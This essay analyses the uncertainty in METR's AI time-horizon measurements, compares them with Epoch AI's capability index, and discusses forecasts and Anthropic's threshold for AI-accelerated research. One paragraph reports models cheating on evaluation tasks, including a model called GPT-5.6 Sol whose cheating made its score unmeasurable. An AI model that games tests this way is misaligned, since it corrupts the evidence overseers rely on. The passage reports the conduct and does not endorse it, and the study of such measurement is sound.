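The intervals of all five models in METR's table overlap. For two reasons, overlap is a poor test of whether METR can tell any of them apart.

The less important reason applies even if the errors in two scores are independent. For the order to be wrong, both scores would have to be off in opposite directions, and two large errors of that kind seldom coincide. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a time horizon of 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This overlaps with the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end is 10.4 hours. Yet the 3.6-fold gap between their time horizons is statistically significant even if the errors are independent.

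The more important reason is that the models took the same tasks. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50. Their separate 95% intervals run from about 50 to 70 and from about 40 to 60. If A passed every task that B passed plus ten more, A did better on all ten tasks where their results differ. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 comparisons. If instead A alone passed 30 tasks and B alone passed 20, the totals would be the same, but equally good models would differ by that much about one time in five. The separate intervals are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a paired comparison, which compares the models task by task.

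For time horizons, the standard error of the gap between two models is

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

where a and b are the standard errors of the two scores, in doublings, and r is the correlation between their errors. If an unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores together, r is close to 1 and most of the error cancels. If each model depends on different tasks, r is close to 0 and nothing cancels.

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by one doubling. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 doublings, based on the lower half of the interval for Opus 4.6 and the upper half of the interval for GPT-5.2. If r is 0, the standard error of the gap is 0.86 doublings, so the lead is well within error. The lead becomes significant at an r of roughly 0.6, and at 0.8 the standard error of the gap is down to 0.38. This is only a rough guide, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so lopsided. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 differ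 by a quarter of a doubling, which would not be significant even if r were 0.9.

r cannot be calculated from METR's intervals, because METR draws a fresh set of resamples for each model. To get a paired interval, someone would have to draw one set of tasks, refit both models on it, record the ratio of their time horizons and repeat this thousands of times. METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders could do this, but no one appears to have published the result for Opus 4.6 and its rivals. The closest thing in Barry's note is a task-by-task comparison with Opus 4.5 on six public tasks. All six were chosen because Opus 4.5 had not passed them every time, so the comparison was bound to favour the newer model.

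In April 2026, the essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's test fails to separate models with obviously different abilities. Its example is GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. According to the essay, anyone who had used both knew that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better, yet METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially. The essay attributed this to a shortage of long tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 94% of attempts at tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information about its limit.

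Lawrence Chan of METR agreed that the intervals are large and that the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the task suite could measure accurately. But Chan said that most of the uncertainty comes from the suite, which all the models share, so differences between models are "generally significant". Chan suggested that METR needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

Chan's argument is correct in principle, but it holds only if r is high, and the reply included no figure for r. METR had said in its January note that comparisons are only slightly more certain than the scores, which suggests a low r. Both statements could be true if Chan meant models that are far apart and METR meant models that are close together. Chan is probably right about GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but even a paired comparison would probably find no significant difference between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

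The essay also objected that METR didn't test models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. The objection was withdrawn because METR had tried both and found no significant difference from its usual scaffold.

### METR's order and Epoch AI's

Epoch AI has scored the same models on different tests, so its scores can be used to check METR's ranking. The table also includes GPT-5, which Lee gives a time horizon of about three hours on METR's tasks. Epoch's ECI scores are from September 2026 and are shown with 90% intervals.

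| Model | METR, 50% time horizon | METR rank | ECI (90% interval) | ECI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1 | 154.98 (153.3 to 156.6) | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2 | 154.61 (152.5 to 157.1) | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3 | 153.31 (151.7 to 155.1) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 4 | 156.49 (154.6 to 158.4) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 5 | 149.97 (148.0 to 152.7) | 6 |
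| GPT-5 | about 3 hours | 6 | 150.00 (fixed) | 5 |

Six models make 15 pairs, and the two lists order four of those pairs differently. GPT-5.4 is ahead of Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the ECI but behind all three on METR's tasks. The fourth pair is GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which are 0.03 points apart on the ECI.

METR's order disagrees with the index mostly where the gap between two models' ECI scores is within the margin of error. If the errors in the ECI scores are independent, nine of the 15 gaps are larger than the 90% margin of error, and METR's order agrees on eight of those nine. Of the other six, it agrees on three and reverses three, which is the rate expected by chance. The errors are probably not fully independent, because Epoch AI fits all the models together, so a few of the six gaps may be better established than this calculation shows.

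The only reversal among the nine is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 scores 3.2 points higher on the ECI. At Epoch AI's original conversion of five points to a doubling, GPT-5.4 should have a time horizon of about 9.2 hours, but METR measured 5.7. The two results are still compatible, because 9.2 hours is well inside METR's interval for GPT-5.4. The gap METR measured between the two models is only 4%, which is far too small to contradict the index.

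The largest disagreement is over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. METR gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon 2.1 times as long, while GPT-5.4 is 1.5 points ahead on the ECI. Both gaps are within the margin of error of their own scales if the scores are treated as independent. GPT-5.3-Codex is also ahead of Opus 4.6 on the ECI, by 1.2 points, but behind it on METR's tasks. Some of these reversals may be real, because the ECI covers more subjects than METR's tasks do and models have different strengths.

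Ranking the models by 80% time horizon instead of 50% moves Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of Opus 4.6. METR's order then differs from the ECI's on four of the ten pairs among the five newer models, up from three at 50%. Opus 4.5 is last of the five on both METR lists and on the ECI.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. This also gives something close to a paired comparison, since every interval describes a distance from those two models. All four models from GPT-5.2 onward have intervals entirely above 150, so the index separates them from GPT-5, but Opus 4.5's interval includes 150. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so Epoch AI's index, too, falls just short of separating it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the April essay called the two obviously different.

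Cheating by models made some later placements impossible. Metavert, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, reports that already in February and March 2026, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The first figure would put it just behind Opus 4.6 and the other two far ahead, but METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. On the ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol is six points ahead of Opus 4.6.

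## Why a slope survives errors that reorder models

METR's correction of March 2026 took two and a half hours off the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but METR's doubling time for models since 2023 only went from 131 days to about 129. A rate can hold steady like this because a fitted line responds to only some of the errors in the scores behind it. To see which ones, write each model's score as three parts:

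log₂(h) = trend + s + u

The trend is the straight line a + b × (release date). The shared error s is the same for every model, as when METR's professionals worked slowly. The last part, u, is the model's own error, from tasks that happened to suit it, lucky attempts or a scaffold that worked well with it. It also includes any real departure from the trend, because a model that was ahead of its time looks the same in the fit as one that METR scored too high.

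The least-squares slope is

slope = (sum of (x − m) × log₂(h)) / S

where, as before, x is a model's release date, m the average date and S the sum of the squared distances from it. Adding s to every score adds s times the sum of (x − m) to the top of the fraction. Distances from an average always sum to zero, so the slope stays exactly the same. The whole line moves up or down without tilting.

Own errors do affect the slope, but they partly offset each other. If they are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, then

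standard error of the slope = σ / √S

Because S depends on squared distances, spreading the same number of models over twice the time halves the error in the slope, while testing twice as many models in the same period divides it by only about 1.4.

Shared error can't change the order of the models either. The slope is more reliable than the order of neighbouring models because it is estimated from scores many months apart, and over that time the trend changes scores by much more than the errors do.

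### Twelve models, two months apart

Suppose that twelve models are released at two-month intervals and that the true doubling time is four months. Each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, or 0.585 doublings. The release dates are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 months either side of their average, so S, the sum of the squared distances from that average, is 572 and its square root is 23.9. The standard error of the slope is 0.585 / 23.9, or 0.0245 doublings per month. With a true slope of 0.25 doublings per month, 95% of fitted slopes would be between 0.202 and 0.298, or doubling times between 3.4 and 4.9 months.

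Two models released a month apart on this trend differ by a quarter of a doubling. The difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 0.585 × √2, or 0.83 doublings, so they come out in the wrong order 38% of the time.

| Months between releases | True ratio of time horizons | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.5% |
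| 12 | 8 | about 1 in 7,000 |

On average, three of the eleven neighbouring pairs in the series would be in the wrong order, even though the same scores give the slope to within 20%.

A single wrong score has a limited effect on the slope. If the newest model's score is twice what it should be, the fitted doubling time falls from 4.0 months to 3.7. The same error in the sixth model's score changes it by less than 1%. AISI could therefore leave out any one of its models and still get a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

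A factor of 1.5 is a realistic error. On TH1.1, the six record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 scatter around their own trend line with a standard deviation of about 0.66 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. Most of this scatter comes from the two versions of GPT-4, the first well above the line and the second well below it.

A shorter series gives a much less precise slope. For the first six models, S is only 70, and the 95% range for the doubling time runs from 2.6 to 8.9 months. Detecting an acceleration means comparing two such slopes. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. If the first six models followed the slower rate and the last six the faster, the difference between the two fitted slopes would be only about one and a half times its standard error, and an analyst could easily miss it. The real series go back further,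 but their average slope is still better established than any change in slope.

The example also assumes that errors are either common to all models or independent, but many are neither. Results for two models of similar strength depend on the same tasks near the models' limit, so a mistake in those tasks affects both without affecting much weaker models. Such shared errors make the ranking of close models more reliable and the slope less reliable. If the twelve models form six neighbouring pairs and both models in each pair have the same error, each pair always comes out in the right order, but the range for the doubling time widens to between 3.2 and 5.5 months.

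### Changing the human times

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested the argument by reanalysing METR's data. The reanalysis allowed for three things that METR's task lengths don't account for: people's failed attempts, the small number of attempts behind many of the averages, and the rough estimates used for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress.

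If that error is the same factor for every task, the doubling time cannot change, so this variant adds no evidence about the rate.

The variants that could have changed the slope are better evidence. People probably fail long tasks more often than short ones, so counting failures could have lengthened the long tasks most and raised the newest models' scores most. ErnestScribbler found gains ranging from 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model gained 28% and the newest 47%, the difference would be only a fifth of a doubling. The record doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the slope would change by about 3%.

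METR's January note lists more choices that mostly affect the level. Using the ordinary average of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have finished faster than the people METR hired. The note's author considers the slope of the long-run trend one of the most important numbers in the original paper, and the exact time horizon of any particular model much less important.

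According to the note, it makes little difference whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. A line through the nine record-setting models from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 170 days with the lower figure and 192 with the higher one. A sixfold error in the score with the most influence on the line therefore changes the rate by about an eighth. METR's long-run figure stayed at 196 days when the tasks changed partly because it covers a long period, and not only because old scores were reused.

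*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) changed the statistics instead of the human times. Moss fitted an item response model to the TH1.1 results, letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1) was almost the same as METR's, but the 80% time horizons were roughly ten times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.8 minutes, compared with about 15 in METR's original paper.

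Moss's 80% figures may well be too low. In the comments, a statistician who does some work for METR said that a similar model had given 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that Moss had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Moss's figures are lower than METR's and the statistician's are higher, and we can't tell from the data which are closer to the truth. Moss describes the effect on the trend as just a shift in level.

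A narrow range for the slope doesn't show that the trend is straight. Moss fitted four shapes to the same results: steady exponential growth, two forms of accelerating growth, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well.

### Ability without the assumption about human time

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI models without this assumption, they started from the common-steepness version of METR's formula:

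log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − β × log₂(t)

Their Model 1 replaces log₂(t) with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that never falls as tasks get longer. The data determine its shape, which is the same for every AI model.

Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which is the value of f for the task's length plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself. It also allows repeated attempts at the same task to have similar outcomes. If attempts were independent, an AI model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of the tasks it tries, but the actual figure is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and METR can do little to reduce a model's own error by rerunning the same tasks.

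To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on twelve measures, which combined four ways of scoring a prediction with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models did better than the straight-line version on all twelve.

The improvement came mainly from AI models of the GPT-4 period, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because the nearly flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes affects them most. Some of their new time horizons are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three versions are nearly the same. Moss had seen little curvature in the same relationship, but Moss's model assumed a straight line with the tasks scattered around it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape directly and tested it on held-out tasks, so their evidence for the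 flat stretch is stronger.

The flat stretch can't change the order of the models, because f never falls and is the same for all of them, so a model with more ability always has the longer time horizon. It can change the gaps between models, since a small difference in ability inside the flat stretch becomes a large difference in time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted Model 2's ability scores, instead of its time horizons, against release date, stretching and shifting the scale to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons and accounted for 99.6% of their variation (R² = 0.996). They were visibly closer to METR's figures than Model 2's own time horizons were.

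This happens because METR's method estimates each model's position from all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. The paper concludes that METR may have been measuring ability all along, and that if f isn't straight, the results shouldn't be called time horizons. In that case, METR's slope is still a good estimate of how fast ability on these tasks grows, but it is a less reliable estimate of how fast the length of the tasks grows, at least while the best models were inside the flat stretch.

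### The flat stretch and the break of 2024

The best models were in that stretch around the time the trend seems to have bent. On TH1.1, GPT-4 scored about three and a half minutes in March 2023, GPT-4o scored about five in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. Counted in doublings, nearly three quarters of the climb from five minutes to an hour was below 30 minutes.

Suppose that each doubling in this stretch requires only a quarter of the usual gain in ability. A steady improvement that normally doubles time horizons every four months would then raise the record from 2 minutes to 30 minutes in about four months instead of sixteen. A chart of the results would show a sudden acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though ability had grown at a constant rate.

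Nguyen and Fithian didn't test for a break, so the following is an inference from the two sets of results. The flat stretch probably didn't create the break in METR's published series, though it could distort a series of true task lengths in this way. METR's figures follow ability closely, and ability doesn't jump when a model enters the flat stretch. Over a range of about eight doublings, an R² of 0.996 leaves typical differences of around a sixth of a doubling, too small to produce much of a bend. The flat stretch is also a feature of METR's tasks, so it can't explain why the ECI bent in the same year.

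One could test this by fitting the two-line trend separately to the ability scores and to Model 2's time horizons. If the break appeared only in the time horizons, the flat stretch would be the likely cause. If it appeared in both, it would still face Lewis's objection that nobody knows whether a unit of ability means the same at every level.

### Errors that change with date

An error that is larger for newer models affects the slope directly. If it grows by c doublings a month, the fitted slope is b + c, and testing more models does nothing to reduce it. Here are four such errors applied to the series of twelve models, with sizes chosen for illustration:

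| Source of error | Assumed effect | Fitted doubling time, if the true one is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | true time horizons of the newest three models are 30% below the measured ones | 3.6 months |
| Stronger people timed on harder tasks | newest score is too low by a factor of 1.5, oldest is right, steady drift between | 4.5 months |
| More competition for each record | two equally good candidates per record at the start, five at the end | 3.8 months |
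| Training aimed at tested skills | newest score is too high by a factor of 2, oldest is right, steady drift between | 3.4 months |

Saturation makes the newest scores noisier, and these are among the scores that most influence the slope. If the last three models in the example have twice the error of the others, the range for the doubling time widens from 3.4–4.9 months to 3.1–5.6 months. Errors in task lengths can also bias the slope, because they probably inflate the strongest models' 50% time horizons most, as Barry's note for METR suggests.

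METR may have timed stronger professionals on its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data. Stronger professionals finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional. The newest models' time horizons would then be too short, and real progress would be faster than METR reports. Even if METR assigned people at random, using only successful attempts could have a similar effect, because the people who succeed at a very hard task are likely to be the better ones.

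METR's January note credits the author's colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks could misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025. The author still expects little effect on the overall doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. An error that doubled the estimated lengths of the longest tasks but not the shortest would add only one doubling to that range. The estimated acceleration is more sensitive to such an error because it depends on a much shorter part of the range.

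Measured and estimated task lengths may behave differently. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used repeated attempts at METR's tasks to study whether a model becomes more likely to fail as it gets further into a task. For five leading models in the TH1 data, the risk of failure appeared to rise, under several assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In TH1.1, the result depended on whether METR had measured or estimated the human times. This doesn't show which way the estimates are wrong, but it is a reason to fit the trend with and without them.

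**Uneven difficulty per doubling.** Longer tasks may include other flat stretches, or steep ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship found so far should continue for new tasks of more than a day, and they warn that checks based on a straight-line model would not detect a change. A steep stretch would make progress seem to stall. This error has no row in the table because its effect depends on when the best models reach the stretch and on how much of the period the trend covers.

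Record-setting models are more likely to have scores that are too high, so a trend line fitted to them is biased upward. If two equally good models compete for a record and their scores have the error assumed in the example, the higher score is on average 0.33 doublings too high. With five such models, it is 0.68 doublings too high, a factor of 1.6. A constant bias raises the line without changing its slope, but if more developers compete for records over time, the bias grows and makes the slope steeper.

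It also grows with the measurement error. If the number of candidates rises from two to five and saturation doubles the error of the newest scores, the fitted doubling time falls to about 3.4 months. The gaps in METR's coverage reduce it, because they leave fewer candidates that could get a lucky high score. Analysts can avoid most of the problem by choosing models without looking at their scores, as Epoch AI did in the version of its forecasting test that used only three developers' main numbered releases.

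**Training aimed at tested skills.** *How to game the METR plot*, by the pseudonymous shash42 (2025), points out that METR had only 14 tasks of one to four hours when the best models had time horizons in that range. The subject of each task was public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on those subjects, perhaps unintentionally. The main example is cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of the tasks of two to four hours, and shash42 suspects this was because there were only six, mostly from such contests, and developers were then wary of teaching models to hack.

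If one developer trains this way, its model rises in the ranking and the slope hardly moves. The slope becomes too steep only if developers as a group do more of it every year. That is plausible, because they have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024. METR concedes in its January note that its gradable tasks would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to not overstate real-world performance at all.

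One reply to shash42 was that the trend doesn't rest on those few tasks, because it goes back six years and other datasets show exponential growth too. A critic of METR's graph, writing on the site Transformer, rejected this defence, arguing that the other benchmarks have many of the same faults, including guessed task times and unrealistic tasks, and that developers train for all of them. The critic is right that agreement between such benchmarks can't rule out a drift common to all of them. But a fault that has been equally bad throughout affects only the trend's level, not its slope, and most of the faults the critic lists could be of that kind.

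Gains from training are also partly real, since a model trained on programming does get better at programming. But it may not have improved as fast at other work.

The drift would have to be large to account for most of the recent rate. In the example, a true doubling time of seven months would look like four only if training inflated the newest score about five times as much as the oldest, in less than two years. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark and workplace time horizons at OpenAI, so a drift of that size is possible, but four months of data can't show whether the gap is growing.

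## What forecasts and safety thresholds need: the rate or the placement

Forecasts of AI risk often ask when models will be able to do some amount of work unaided, such as a month of a skilled person's work. Given a time horizon and a doubling time, the calculation is short:

months until the target = log₂(target / current time horizon) × doubling time

The best public model in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues had a time horizon of 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take log₂(167/27), or 2.63, more doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a model would get there in 9.5 months, around September 2027. At AISI's February figure of 4.7 months it would take 12.4 months, and at METR's original seven months it would take 18.4, until about June 2028.

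The forecast also depends on the starting point. The timing error that ErnestScribbler tested moves every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which take 4.3 months at the fastest of the three rates, so the wait of 9.5 months could be about five months or nearly fourteen.

An error in the level shifts the forecast date by the same number of months however distant the target is, while the shift from an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling still needed. This table assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and compares the 2.3-fold level error with a 20% error in the doubling time, which is about the size of METR's uncertainty for models since 2023.

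| Target | Doublings needed | Months to target | Shift from level error, months | Shift from rate error, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week, 40 hours | 0.6 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Working month, 167 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Working year, 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Ten working years, 20,000 hours | 9.5 | 34 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

Errors in the level and the rate affect the forecast date equally when the target is six doublings away, at tasks that take about ten months of work. The level error matters more for closer targets, and the rate error matters more for those further away. For tasks that take a working week, the level error is longer than the predicted wait, so a model may already have passed that target. If the rate is uncertain by about 30%, the difference between doubling times of 3.6 and 4.7 months, the rate error outweighs the level error beyond four doublings.

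Only the level matters here, so the order of neighbouring models does not affect the date. A forecaster can also avoid most of the error in a single model's score by starting from the trend line's current value instead of the newest score, though an error in the human times would remain.

The required success rate can matter more than either error. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. The gap is 3.4 doublings, so the dates above would be about a year later for anyone who needs 80% reliability. The formula also assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate until they reach the target. That assumption would fail if there is a flat stretch between 27 and 167 hours like the one Nguyen and Fithian found.

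### A forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR published a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. It predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. When the forecast was published, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Growth at the average rate since 2019 would have raised the record to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra predicted a higher figure because progress might have sped up.

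Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had scored 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it very plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra now guessed more than 100 hours.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is a sixth of a doubling above the January median. The March guess was too high by at least 1.9 doublings, or about seven months of progress.

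For the January forecast to be right, time horizons had to grow from five hours to 24 by the end of the year, doubling every 5.8 months. For the March forecast, they had to grow from 12 hours to 100, doubling every 3.5 months, which is almost exactly the rate METR later measured. The March forecast still missed the actual time horizon, and the January forecast came close to it despite having the wrong rate.

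The new task set probably explains much of this. METR measured the 27 hours on TH2, whose tasks are harder, while both of Cotra's forecasts were about tasks like those in TH1.1. On TH1.1, Claude Mythos Preview scored 17.4 hours in the spring. At the 131-day doubling time METR found with that set, the record would have reached about 54 hours by November, which is roughly midway between the two forecasts when measured in doublings. Cotra had warned in March that METR might struggle to write tasks hard enough to settle the question.

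Cotra's revision also shows how much one placement can affect a forecast. On the January trend, the record should have been 6.7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 scored higher, though its score was very uncertain. Measured in doublings, that higher score accounts for about two fifths of the change from 24 hours to 100, and a faster assumed rate accounts for the rest. But Cotra also had other evidence, including software projects that AI agents had completed, such as a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months.

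The March essay also gives a reason the formula might put distant targets too late. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and people nearly always split up a project of several years. If models could reliably do 80-hour pieces, some could plan a large project while others carried out the parts. The 3.6 doublings from a working month to a working year might then take much less than the 13 months the formula gives. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

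### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that distant targets could instead come much later. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It therefore grows at a rate of

e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

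where e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when this product rises by 1%. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. In the long run, efficiency grows r times as fast as the compute for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, then

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the paper infers that e is constant. If it is, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months.

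To test whether e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude (R² = 0.91), though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the result decisive.

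They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. The 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% time horizon reaches it seven years later than the simple trend predicts. The delay is longer at 80% because less of the growth happens before the slowdown.

Those dates are based on the old doubling time of seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% time horizon would pass a working month in 2027, before the slowdown begins. But if the growth of compute halved at the start of 2028, reaching a working year would take 31 months from November 2026 instead of 22.

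The paper assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the paper says its model would stop being accurate once such a loop began. METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed public evidence on whether one has begun.

### A threshold set on the rate itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages risks as its models improve, includes a threshold for the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than faster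 growth in compute or other inputs.

An earlier version of the policy referred to fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified the wording after readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers.

A threshold would be reached long before the other reading implies if it refers to researchers' productivity rather than capabilities, as a calculation in Cotra's essay shows. If training compute grows at rate c and algorithmic efficiency at rate a, capabilities grow at c + a. To double the total while c stays the same, a has to rise to c + 2a, which is three times its old value if the two rates were equal and 2.5 times if c was half of a. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of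 labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra's rough final guess is tenfold.

In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the same report put the speedup closer to twofold. METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

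METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main public evidence in their assessment is the 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

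METR's 1.9 was higher than a previous estimate of about 1.7, from the safety report for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Mowshowitz explains that the difference came from newer models that Anthropic had not released. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible. METR placed them on the chart by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them, but used Anthropic's scores for them instead of testing them itself.

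Whether the rate crosses a threshold can therefore depend on the placement of one or two models. Suppose that six models are released at two-month intervals after the change in pace, and that the newest scores three points too high, about half the width of Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5. That error raises the fitted slope by 2.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier pace on Epoch AI's index was about 12.5 points a year, so the ratio of the new pace to the earlier one rises by 0.2, enough to move it from 1.8 to 2.0.

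The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment of about two rests partly on evidence other than benchmarks.

On the second condition, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. That is near Cotra's tenfold, but METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

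Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, including the reasons for the 80% figure. The company said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The AECI figures alone could not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, since both 1.4 and 1.9 are below two and the interval extends well above it.

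Cotra, who had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic agreed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The rate of progress thus led to a warning even though the newest model's placement did not. Zinner points out that both documents can be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

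### Limits that stay in one place

In September, during METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers in an essay to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits on the level of measures such as pretraining loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text after its first phase of training. A company would promise not to cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The rate of progress could be used to estimate how soon a company was likely to reach a limit, but whether it had to stop would depend on the loss of a particular model.

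In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a company could make its models considerably more capable without getting closer to the limit.

Other decisions concern one model from the start:

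| Decision | Number it needs most | Error that could change it |
|---|---|---|
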